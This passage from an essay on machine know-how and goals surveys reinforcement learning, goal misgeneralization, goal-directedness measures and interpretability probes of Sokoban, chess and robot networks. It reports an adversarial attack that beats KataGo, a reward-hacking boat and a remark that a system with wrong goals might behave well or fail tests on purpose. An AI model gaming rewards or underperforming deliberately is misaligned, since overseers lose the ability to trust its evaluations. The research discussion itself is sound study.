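Gillies is more willing to credit trained networks with know-how. He argues that deep neural networks, which have many layers of artificial neurons, have it because they do things that count as know-how when people do them, such as recognising faces, translating or playing Go. We check whether someone can play the piano by asking her to play. People often can't explain such skills either, so it would be unfair to deny that a network has know-how because it can't explain what it does.

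Gillies thinks networks generally lack knowledge with a rationale. His example is the rule that day turns to night and back within 24 hours. Ancient peoples had seen this happen every day of their lives, but the rule fails near the poles. Astronomy explains why the rule holds where it does and where it stops holding. Similarly, a judge who is right most of the time must still give reasons that an appeal court can examine. In Gillies's view, if a network is too complicated to understand, nobody can connect its conclusions with the rest of human knowledge in this way.

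This argument is stronger for image classifiers than for language models. A language model can write out a proof or a legal argument, and people can check each step without knowing what the weights are doing. The written steps give us a rationale for the conclusion, though the model may have reached it another way.

Gillies's test for know-how is also very easy to pass. If successful performance is enough, Block's lookup table knows how to hold a conversation and a pocket calculator knows how to multiply. Gillies himself mentions networks that mistake an elephant for a car after someone changes a few pixels. Such errors give us evidence about what a network's skill depends on that its usual success rate doesn't.

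### Whether know-how can be lucky

Cath's *Knowing How Without Knowing That* describes Charlie, who changes a light bulb by following instructions that are right by accident. Charlie has never seen the end of a light bulb, so he consults *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*. Its author had a grudge and filled the book with false instructions. But in a single copy, which Charlie happens to read, a computer error at the printer's replaced the entry on light bulbs with random text that happens to be exactly right.

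Cath agrees that Charlie's belief is too lucky to be knowledge, but thinks the luck doesn't affect whether he knows how to change a bulb. If Cath is right on both points, know-how can't be knowledge of a fact.

In another of Cath's cases, a clown teaches Jodie to juggle on Saturday. Jodie sometimes "remembers" learning things she never learned, and she has an extremely reliable device that detects these false memories. On Sunday the device goes off by mistake, so she stops believing that the clown's method is a way to juggle. Cath says she still knows how to juggle. This case is harder for intellectualists, because Jodie doesn't even have the belief. They could say she still has it in the sense that she would use the method if someone handed her three balls, but then they have to define belief by action, and accept all the difficulties of that definition.

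Stanley has the opposite intuition about a trainee pilot called Bob. Bob's instructor, Henry, is an impostor who intends to give him bad advice but is so incompetent that all of it is good. Henry has also set the flight simulator to respond at random, but by chance it responds exactly as a real plane would. Stanley says there is a good sense in which Bob doesn't know how to fly. Ted Poston replies that Bob would fly just as well as anyone from a normal flight school.

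Carter and Pritchard's *Knowledge-How and Epistemic Luck* describes Stanley's reply to Cath. If Charlie had read in the misprint *where to buy* a light bulb, we would be just as inclined to say that he knew where to buy one, yet Stanley thinks that knowing where to buy something is knowing a fact. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teacher hands out cards with the names of cities, and only one says "Vienna". It is natural to say that the child with that card "knows" the capital of Austria. These examples suggest that we sometimes say "knows" when we only mean "has the right answer", which weakens Cath's argument considerably.

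Carter and Pritchard think you can have know-how despite environmental luck, but not knowledge of facts. Suppose you see a big hairy dog in a field, take it for a sheep, and are right that there is a sheep in the field because one is standing behind the dog. You don't know there is a sheep, because luck intervenes between what you saw and the truth. Environmental luck is different. Suppose you are looking at a real sheep, but the field is full of convincing fakes that you could easily have looked at instead. In their view, this also prevents you from knowing there is a sheep.

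Carter and Pritchard argue that environmental luck doesn't prevent understanding. In their example, Campbell's house burns down and he asks a fire officer why. She correctly tells him that the wiring was faulty. She is the only real officer there, and the others are dressed up for a party and would have made something up. Carter and Pritchard say that Campbell doesn't know that the wiring caused the fire but does understand why his house burned down. They think know-how is like understanding in this respect. So if Charlie had picked the one honest guide from a shelf of misleading ones, he would know how to change a bulb without strictly knowing that his method works.

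This depends on the claim that you don't know there is a sheep when you are looking straight at one. Many epistemologists accept that claim, but I am not sure they should. If you do know, the honest guide gives Charlie both kinds of knowledge, and there is no difference to explain.

Experiments haven't settled whether luck can undermine know-how. *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* (Pavese, Henne and Beddor, 2023) reports evidence that it can, and that luck can also undermine acting on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the results of a 2019 study as mixed.

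Cath's view may appeal partly because Charlie's luck is over before he touches the bulb, and the instructions will work just as well next year. Al, by contrast, is lucky during the throw, so his luck doesn't help him with the next dart. Someone can succeed reliably after acquiring an ability by luck, but not if they need luck every time. Farkas agrees that Charlie can reliably change a bulb but doesn't think there is an achievement behind it yet.

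A trained pole-balancing network could have exactly the same weights as one that got them by chance, but the trained network would have them because they worked, so it would be no coincidence that it has weights that work. It doesn't follow that the network appreciates that its weights work, as Farkas would want it to.

### What the concept decides

Observing beavers can't show that Farkas is wrong to deny them practical knowledge, because a philosopher who applies the concept more broadly can agree with her about everything the beaver does. The two have chosen to study different achievements. Which concept is better depends partly on what we want it for. If you are about to board Bob's plane, you mainly want to know whether he can fly it, and it hardly matters how he learned. But how Bob learned matters a great deal if you are deciding whether to send more trainees to Henry.

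Once we have chosen a concept, we still need evidence to apply it. Farkas's account requires evidence of how an agent acquired its ability, Löwenstein's of what the agent understands, and Paul's of how flexible its behaviour is. Flexibility can be hard to establish even for the sphex wasp. Jean-Henri Fabre, the naturalist who moved the crickets in the nineteenth century, also found wasps that stopped checking the burrow after two or three attempts and dragged the cricket straight in.

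## What a policy's behaviour shows about its skills and goals

Engineers can record every step by which a policy acquires an ability, whereas nobody saw how Fabre's wasps acquired their routine. Many policies learn through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The policy acts, a program gives the result a score, called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the policy's weights so that actions followed by high rewards become more probable. This cycle may repeat millions of times.

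### How a score changes the weights

The four-weight controller always makes the same push in the same situation, so it never tries anything new. To let it learn, suppose that it pushes right with a probability that depends on the sum *s*:

*P*(right) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ)

If *s* is 0, the controller is as likely to push left as right. In the first situation described earlier, *s* was 0.38, which gives a probability of 0.59.

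The basic policy-gradient rule changes each weight in the direction that makes the action just taken more probable, by an amount that depends on how much better than usual things went afterwards. In symbols,

**w** ← **w** + *η*(*R* − *b*) ∇ log *π*(*a* | *o*)

Here **w** is the list of weights, and *π*(*a* | *o*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* after observing *o*. *R* is the total reward after the action, *b* is the average reward, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the change. The symbol ∇ stands for a list of how fast the logarithm of that probability rises as each weight rises.

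For a push to the right, that list is the four inputs multiplied by 1 − *P*(right), or 0.41. Suppose the controller pushes right and the pole then stays up for 10 steps longer than average. If *η* is 0.1, then *η*(*R* − *b*) is 1. The cart's position was 0.5, so the weight on position rises by 0.41 × 0.5, from 1.0 to 1.2. The other three weights change slightly, and the probability of pushing right in that situation rises to 0.62. If the pole had fallen 10 steps sooner than average, every weight would have changed in the opposite direction and the probability would have dropped to 0.56.

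A single push may get credit for something it didn't cause, but such errors tend to cancel out over many attempts.

The reward appears in this rule only as a multiplier. It isn't one of the controller's four inputs, and the controller would keep balancing the pole if someone deleted the scoring program after training. The same weights could even exist without any reward, since Oller and colleagues found working weights by chance and Claude wrote some for Kundu. So even if a reward shaped a policy, the policy may not represent the reward. A large network might represent it, but showing this would take separate evidence.

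The reward affects which abilities a policy acquires. *Habitats* (2026) describes policies trained on a cart and pole with unusual rewards. One reward favours spinning the pole as fast as possible in either direction. Another favours letting it hang straight down while the cart moves at a moderate speed. An observer who assumed that the policy trained on the second reward was meant to balance the pole would think it had learned nothing.

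### Between habit and skill

Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, ask what kind of ability this sort of training produces. They start from Ryle's distinction between habits and skills, and add that both differ from the fragility of a glass because agents have to acquire them through practice. Like the glass, a chess program made of hand-written rules acquires nothing through practice, so an opponent can beat it with the same strategy every day and it will never develop a reply. But a reinforcement learner acquires its abilities through feedback on what it does, so they credit it with the kind of abilities that agents have.

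They think simple learners, such as pole balancers, have something like habits, while programs that play Go have something more like skills. But they also find four differences from human abilities, so they propose a third, "blended" kind.

A trained policy differs from a skilled person in how it acquires its ability. It can be hard to tell which features of the training data a policy has picked up on, and engineers can copy a finished policy to another machine, whereas a pianist can't copy her skill to a pupil. A policy also doesn't get rusty, tired or nervous, but it may fail in conditions only slightly different from those in training, including some that wouldn't trouble a person. It adapts less easily, too. A driver soon gets used to a strange car or to driving on the other side of the road, while a policy often needs more training.

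Policies don't lose their abilities through lack of practice, which is a difficulty for this account. Kasirzadeh and McGeer argue that human abilities last only as long as practice maintains them, and that practice keeps revising a skill. But engineers often freeze a policy's weights before they put it to use. From then on, its ability is as stable as the fragility of a glass, and it may lose to the same strategy every day, like the chess program. It seems to have stopped learning, unlike Ryle's skilled agent.

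One could reply that the skill belongs to the policy together with its training procedure. This would make sense for a system that engineers keep retraining, but the skill would then belong to something much larger than the policy.

Learning doesn't always require a change of weights. Suppose a larger network received a record of its last few pushes and of how the cart moved after each one. Even with fixed weights, it could use this record to detect that someone had swapped the wires on the motor, and correct its mistake by reversing its pushes. The correction would last only until the record was cleared. So frozen weights don't rule out skill in Ryle's sense, and we have to test whether the policy corrects errors after training.

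Kasirzadeh and McGeer also conclude that a skilled person is responsible for what she does in a basic sense, because she regulates her own performance and has some understanding of which features of a situation are reasons to act one way or another. They leave open whether reinforcement learners could respond to reasons in this way, although they find it plausible that the difference between these learners and skilled people is one of degree. Moral responsibility would also require responding to *moral* reasons.

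They suggest that holding such systems to account might work as corrective feedback, but feedback can't directly change a frozen policy with no memory. A complaint about a delivery robot's driving, for example, can change how it drives only if the complaint reaches the engineers.

### How wide a skill has to be

Go programs seem to be the clearest examples of policies with a skill. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (Lyre, 2019) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned to imitate moves from a database of human games and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. The next year a version called AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing itself, beat AlphaGo 100–0.

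But Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, while keeping KataGo's weights fixed. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games, even though KataGo searched about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

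Amateurs can beat the attacker at Go, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captures. KataGo usually estimates its own chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

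KataGo's developers then started some of its practice games from positions with such rings. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker, but after more training the attacker won 47% of games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested several later repairs by training new attackers against them.

| Repair to KataGo | Positions searched per move | Games won by the attacker |
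|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice with rings, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| More practice, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with later attacks too, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against changing attackers | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against changing attackers | 65,536 | 42% |

The attacker with the 91% success rate used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, but all the others used rings. One repaired version never lost to the original attacker but lost 92% of its games after Tseng and colleagues retrained that attacker. They also built a strong Go program around a different type of network, and it was vulnerable to the ring too.

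Failure in unusual conditions doesn't always show a lack of skill. The batters who couldn't hit Jennie Finch's pitches still knew how to hit a baseball. But softball is a different game from baseball, while a ring of stones is a legal position in Go that amateurs can handle. If knowing how to play Go means beating people who play in the usual ways, KataGo knows how to play better than anyone, but if it means coping with any opponent who plays legal moves, the versions in the table don't know how. We can't tell from their behaviour which range of opponents to choose.

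We learn more from the failed repairs than from the original defeats. Once a person understands why a ring is in danger, she can apply this to rings of other shapes and sizes. KataGo learned to defend against the rings it had practised with, but then lost to variations that people hardly notice. It doesn't seem to judge whether stones are safe by the general method that an amateur uses.

### The coin at the end of the level

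KataGo's skill failed, but a policy can also keep its skill and use it for something its trainers didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate this experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents usually ran past it and carried on skilfully to the end.

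The reward in CoinRun had been correct, since agents received it only for getting the coin. Once the coin had moved, they did badly by the standard of that reward. By contrast, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a well-known boat-racing experiment in which the reward was for hitting targets. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets instead of finishing the race, and scored about 20% more than human players.

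The agent's success in training couldn't show whether its goal was "get the coin" or "go right", because both lead to the same place. Suppose the agent has a 0.98 probability of reaching the end of a training level under either hypothesis. If it does, the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other, is 0.98/0.98 = 1, and it is still 1 after a thousand successful levels.

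Now put the coin on a ledge halfway along. Suppose that "go right" gives a probability of 0.95 that the agent will run past it, and "get the coin" gives 0.05. If the agent runs past, the likelihood ratio is

0.95 / 0.05 = 19

in favour of "go right". If the two hypotheses seemed equally likely before, the probability of "go right" is now 95%. Someone who had thought "get the coin" ten times as likely should now give "go right" odds of 19 to 10, or about 66%. A single level of the right kind therefore provides more evidence than any number of levels of the wrong kind.

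This calculation compares only two hypotheses. A third, that the agent is heading for the wall at the end of the level, also predicts that it will run past the coin. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

Training also used a critic, a component that estimated how much reward to expect in each situation. Its estimates were highest for positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. So the policy's actions and the critic's estimates fitted different goals, neither of which was reaching the coin.

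### How training affects the goal

More varied training can solve the problem. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

But 2% isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained simulated mice in three kinds of maze and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and an easier substitute called for different behaviour. In two of them, the mice kept pursuing the substitute until this share reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough.

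Rare exceptions may have little effect on the average reward. If the reward per level is between 0 and 1 and the goals differ in 1% of levels, a policy that pursues the wrong goal gets an average reward at most 0.01 lower than one that pursues the right goal. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that favour levels where the policy falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. A mouse that ignores the cheese falls far short whenever the cheese is somewhere unexpected, so these methods make such levels come up more often. The methods usually helped, but several still failed when such levels were extremely rare.

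These experiments test one substitute goal at a time. Brown and Young (2026) examined agents' preferences more widely in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then learned to find a second object. After this training, the researchers put two objects in each maze, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which one the agent reached first.

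These choices were largely consistent, although nothing in training required them to be. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores determines how often the agent should choose one object over the other. For example, if an agent chooses crosses over rings 73% of the time and rings over diamonds 73% of the time, it should choose crosses over diamonds about 88% of the time. Scores worked out from some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

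Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. Brown and Young could also predict many of the preferences from an agent's training history. But colour mattered more in one of the mazes built by Langosco and colleagues, where agents that had learned to find a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. The reward in each experiment was consistent with either preference, so other details of the network and its training must have determined which one the agents learned.

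### Treating a policy as if it had goals

Dennett's intentional stance offers a way to justify saying that the CoinRun agent "wants" to go right. Taking this stance towards something means predicting what it will do by assuming that it has goals and beliefs and acts sensibly given them. For example, you can often predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing anything about its code. According to Dennett, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour.

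By this standard the CoinRun agent has a goal, since "it is going to the right" predicts its path through levels it has never seen. But the standard is easy to meet. We can usefully predict a thermostat by saying it wants the room at 20 degrees, though many people would deny that it wants anything.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin instead judges whether a system is an agent by how it learned. He argues that reinforcement learners are agents and supervised learners are not. Supervised learners learn from examples that come with the right answers, such as pictures labelled "cat" or "dog".

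Supervised and reinforcement learners both learn to respond selectively to their inputs, but a reinforcement learner also becomes sensitive to how its outputs affect what comes next. A classifier's label for one picture doesn't affect the next picture, whereas a pole balancer's push changes the situation it faces at the next step, and training favours pushes that lead to good situations later.

This draws a clear line, but the line can apparently separate two networks that behave identically. Suppose someone records the pushes of a trained pole balancer and uses supervised learning to train a second network to reproduce them. The second network could end up with exactly the same weights, yet Butlin would apparently have to say that only the first is an agent. He could reply that the first network makes its pushes *because* of where such pushes led in the past. That difference wouldn't matter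 to Dennett, for whom the same predictions justify attributing the same goals.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. They measure how much better we can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

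MEG = max over *β* of the average of Σ [log *π*ᵦ(*a* | *o*) − log(1/*n*)]

The sum covers all the policy's decisions, and *n* is the number of actions available each time. *π*ᵦ(*a* | *o*) is the probability that an imaginary agent pursuing the goal would choose the action the policy chose. *β* sets how competent this agent is. When *β* is 0, the agent acts at random, and when *β* is very high, it almost always chooses the best action. The formula uses the value of *β* that best predicts the real policy's actions, so a clumsy policy can still count as goal-directed.

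MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese. Its average logarithm is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50

while a random guess has log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

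The pole balancer also has two actions, so it can score at most 0.69 per push, or 347 for 500 pushes. It would reach this maximum only if every push were clearly the best one for keeping the pole up. When the pole is nearly upright, either push may work almost equally well, so knowing the goal doesn't make the controller's choice much easier to predict. Suppose this is true for half of the pushes, and that for the other half, knowing the goal lets us predict the controller's push with probability 0.99. Each of these 250 pushes then adds log 0.99 − log 0.5 = 0.68, and the total is about 171.

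The total also depends on how long the task lasts. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses a version that stops after 300 steps, which lowers the maximum to 208 for the same weights. A policy that always knocks the pole over as fast as possible can score as high as one that balances it perfectly, because MEG measures how predictable a policy is from the goal, whether the policy pursues that goal or works against it.

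In CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" predict the same actions, so MEG gives them the same score, and an observer couldn't tell them apart either. The score also depends on which goals we consider. If we include goals about the policy's own actions, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation can get the maximum score for the goal of doing just what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a score as evidence and warn that a low one may only mean that we considered the wrong goals.

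*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) takes another approach, comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully. A model scores 0 if it does no better than random choice and 1 if it uses its abilities fully. Suppose a model has to build a tower of blocks but is bad at measuring them. If random choices would give 20% success, its measurements are good enough for 80%, and it achieves 50%, it scores (50 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.5. This separates lack of ability from lack of effort. But it requires a separate test of the relevant abilities, so it is hard to apply to the four-weight controller, which has no ability to test apart from the one it uses.

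*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. The measured value does depend on which possible goals and conditions we choose. But once we have chosen them, how well each goal predicts the behaviour is a matter of fact, so the claim seems too strong if it means that any value is as good as any other.

### Goals, beliefs and hidden motives

We may predict a policy's behaviour well and still not know whether it has an unusual goal or a mistaken belief. Suppose the CoinRun agent pursues coins but can only recognise a coin when it is next to the wall at the end. It would run past a coin on a ledge, just like an agent that only goes right. We could test this by putting a coin next to a wall halfway along the level. If the agent stopped there, it might have recognised the coin or learned to stop at places that look like the end. Each new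 test rules out some combinations of goal and belief, but others remain.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that what we can infer about an agent's goals is strictly limited when its internal model of the world differs from the world itself, according to the summary by Arghal, Chen and colleagues in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026).

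Arghal and colleagues' own experiment shows how ambiguous behaviour can be. They asked a language model to find its way to a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key first. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. In a different grid, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of attempts. The model could have made these moves because it had a second goal of collecting keys, because it mistook the key for something useful, or because it was repeating a pattern from the many stories and games in which keys open doors.

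Watching a system for longer may not help if it behaves differently when it has something to gain. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goals might behave well, or fail a test on purpose, because doing so serves those goals. Athena could also fool the spectators if she were bribed to miss a catch.

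## What is found inside trained policies

Spectators can't look inside Athena's head, but engineers can read and change every number inside a policy. Knowing what the numbers mean is harder. The four-weight controller is easy to read because each of its inputs is labeled. A larger network turns its inputs into thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which have no labels.

### Probes and interventions

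One way to find out what activations mean is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts a particular piece of information from them. A linear probe has a list of weights for each possible answer. It scores each answer by multiplying every activation by its weight and adding up the results, then picks the answer with the highest score.

Suppose a network has two activations for each square of a board, and the probe uses them to predict whether the agent will next push a box up from that square or never push one from it. The probe's weights are (1, 0) for "up" and (−1, 2) for "never". If the activations are (2, 1), "up" scores 2 and "never" scores 0, so the probe predicts "up".

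A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the pole balancer had a fifth input, a copy of the pole's angle, with a weight of zero. A probe could read the angle perfectly from this copy, but changing the copy would not change how the controller pushes.

To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers intervene by changing the activations and watching what happens. A simple intervention adds the probe's weights for one answer to the activations. Adding the weights for "never" turns (2, 1) into (1, 3). Now "up" scores 1, "never" scores 5, and the probe changes its answer. The arithmetic guarantees this change, so it doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers check whether the agent stops pushing boxes from that square.

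### Reading plans in a box-pushing puzzle

Researchers have used both methods on networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. People solve it by planning ahead, because the player can't pull a box and one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays Sokoban very well, although it has no built-in planner or built-in model of what each move does. It learns only from rewards. It has three layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, which form 32 maps of the board called channels. The network carries these over from one move to the next.

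In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this kind and looked for two pieces of information about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could also be "never".

Since the agent never pushes a box from most squares, a probe could get most answers right by always saying "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines how often an answer is right when the probe gives it with how many of the true cases the probe finds. When a probe on the second layer answered "up" for a box, it was right 90.5% of the time, and it found 92.0% of the upward pushes. Its F1 score was

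2 × 0.905 × 0.920 / (0.905 + 0.920) = 0.91

The scores for the other three directions were similar, and the scores for the agent's own steps were about 0.82.

A probe might score well by computing the answer itself. To check this, Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the picture of the board. When the probes were given a square and its eight neighbours, those trained on the second layer scored about 0.93 for the direction of a push, while those trained on the picture scored about 0.4.

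The probes' outputs, drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues call this the agent's plan. The arrows appeared gradually, spreading forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. They also changed in sensible ways. In one level, the path for a box first ran through a short corridor where the agent couldn't have got behind the box to push it. A few steps later, the path took a longer route around the corridor.

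### Changing the plan

To test whether these plans affect what the agent does, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long path, and another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the agent's activations at the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to its activations at the first square of the long route.

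When the intervention targeted the agent's path, the agent solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer was changed. When it targeted the box's path, the box took the long path in 56% to 81% of attempts. Random changes of a similar size worked about 30% of the time for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for the box's. After the intervention, the arrows usually traced the whole long path, although the intervention had added a direction to only one square of it.

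Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on their own copy of the network. They used difficult standard levels and compared several probes.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 72.3% | 7.1% |
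| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but changing what it read had hardly any effect on the agent, as with the copy of the pole's angle. Changing what the probe for pushes read worked much better. In many of the failures, the new push would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%. This probe could also predict more than 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance.

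The low figure for the agent's own moves seems to conflict with the results of Bush and colleagues, but this may reflect a difference in method. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only one square at a time, whereas Bush and colleagues changed several at once, in simple levels with an obvious alternative path. Changing one arrow may not be enough to redirect the agent if the rest of the plan still follows the old route.

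### Extra time

If the network builds its plans step by step, extra time before the first move should improve them. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation, and the plans they read from it became more accurate.

Other levels were designed with a trap. The agent is next to a box, and the box is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box straight onto its target, the box blocks the corridor for good. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long and three extra steps when it was 14 squares long. In the longest corridors, the arrows at first led straight into the trap, and they changed only after the path growing back from the far end had reached the entrance.

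The agent sometimes gives itself extra time. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it often walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. Its plans improved by 0.96 points of F1 score per step while it was circling, compared with 0.60 at similar moments when it wasn't. Making it stand still for the first six steps removed about three quarters of the early circling. Newly trained networks that could also wait, with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, replaced much of the circling with waiting. This is hard to explain unless circling helps by allowing more computation.

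### How the network builds a plan

A probe is added from outside the network, so it would be better to find the plan in the network's own components. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) did this for much of the network. It examined all 96 channels and found that 59 hold paths. In one channel, for example, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box down from there. Erasing what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step cut the network's success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 path channels chosen at random cut it by 41.3%.

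The paths grow through small sets of weights that pass activity from each square to its neighbours. Imagine a box on square 1 of a straight corridor and a target on square 7. The agent has to push the box right from squares 1 to 6. In simplified form, the "right" channel fills up like this:

| Round | Squares active in the "right" channel |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 and 6 |
| 1 | 1, 2 and 5, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

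Growing a path from both ends takes two rounds, while growing it only from the box would take five. Other weights let a path turn, but they are weaker, so a path normally continues straight until something stops it.

Walls produce negative numbers in the network. When a path runs into a wall, these numbers spread back along the path and weaken it, which lets another path grow instead. In one level, making the negative number at a wall positive caused the plan to go straight through the wall. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. Removing the connections that cause this suppression left both paths active. Four other networks, trained separately, had the same main features.

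This account also explains why the agent usually takes the shorter route. The network seems to select whichever path connects first and most strongly. Short paths normally connect first, so this gives nearly the same result as preferring them. Each step reduces the agent's reward, so the network could instead have learned to represent and compare path lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly built paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When each path had two squares missing, the network chose the longer one. When the longer path had three missing and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter one.

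Whether this counts as searching for a plan is less clear. In 2024 the group had concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the best. They had looked for a number representing each plan's value and hadn't found one. In 2025 they argued that the activity along a path works partly like such a value, and that the network is a real example of a system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. The circuit builds, rejects and chooses between paths, but it chooses by a race between them, and nothing in it corresponds to judging one finished plan better than another.

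### Chess and cheese

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network processes each position once and outputs a probability for each move.

The researchers used chess puzzles with a single winning line, such as a knight sacrifice, a forced capture and then checkmate by a rook. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position in which the winning move was weaker. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. If the network looks ahead, copying the square where the rook will later land should affect its choice of first move. In one of the middle layers, copying that square would typically reduce a 50% probability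 of the right first move to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the knight lands, every other square had less than a third of this effect, measured in log odds. A probe could also predict the player's second move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that a chess network looks ahead up to seven moves, counting both players' moves, and evidence that it considers alternative lines. How far it looked ahead depended heavily on the position.

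Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found 11 channels in this network that track the position of the cheese. They could often send the agent to a place with no cheese by raising just one of the 32,768 activations in the middle of the network.

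This worked only partially. The agent sometimes ignored the false cheese, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than changing all 11 channels, so the network must also represent the cheese in other ways. Mini and colleagues also used only three distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One of the distances was the straight line from the agent to the cheese, which mattered even after they accounted for how far the agent would have to walk. So the agent seems to have two goals, one of which becomes stronger when the cheese is near.

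### Robots

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the papers introducing several well-known robot policies didn't analyse the policies' internal representations.

Vision-language-action models are built on language models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) used this to translate parts of the network's internal activity into the closest words, then grouped the parts whose words had similar meanings. Activating groups related to speed or direction changed how a simulated robot and a real robot arm moved, without further training.

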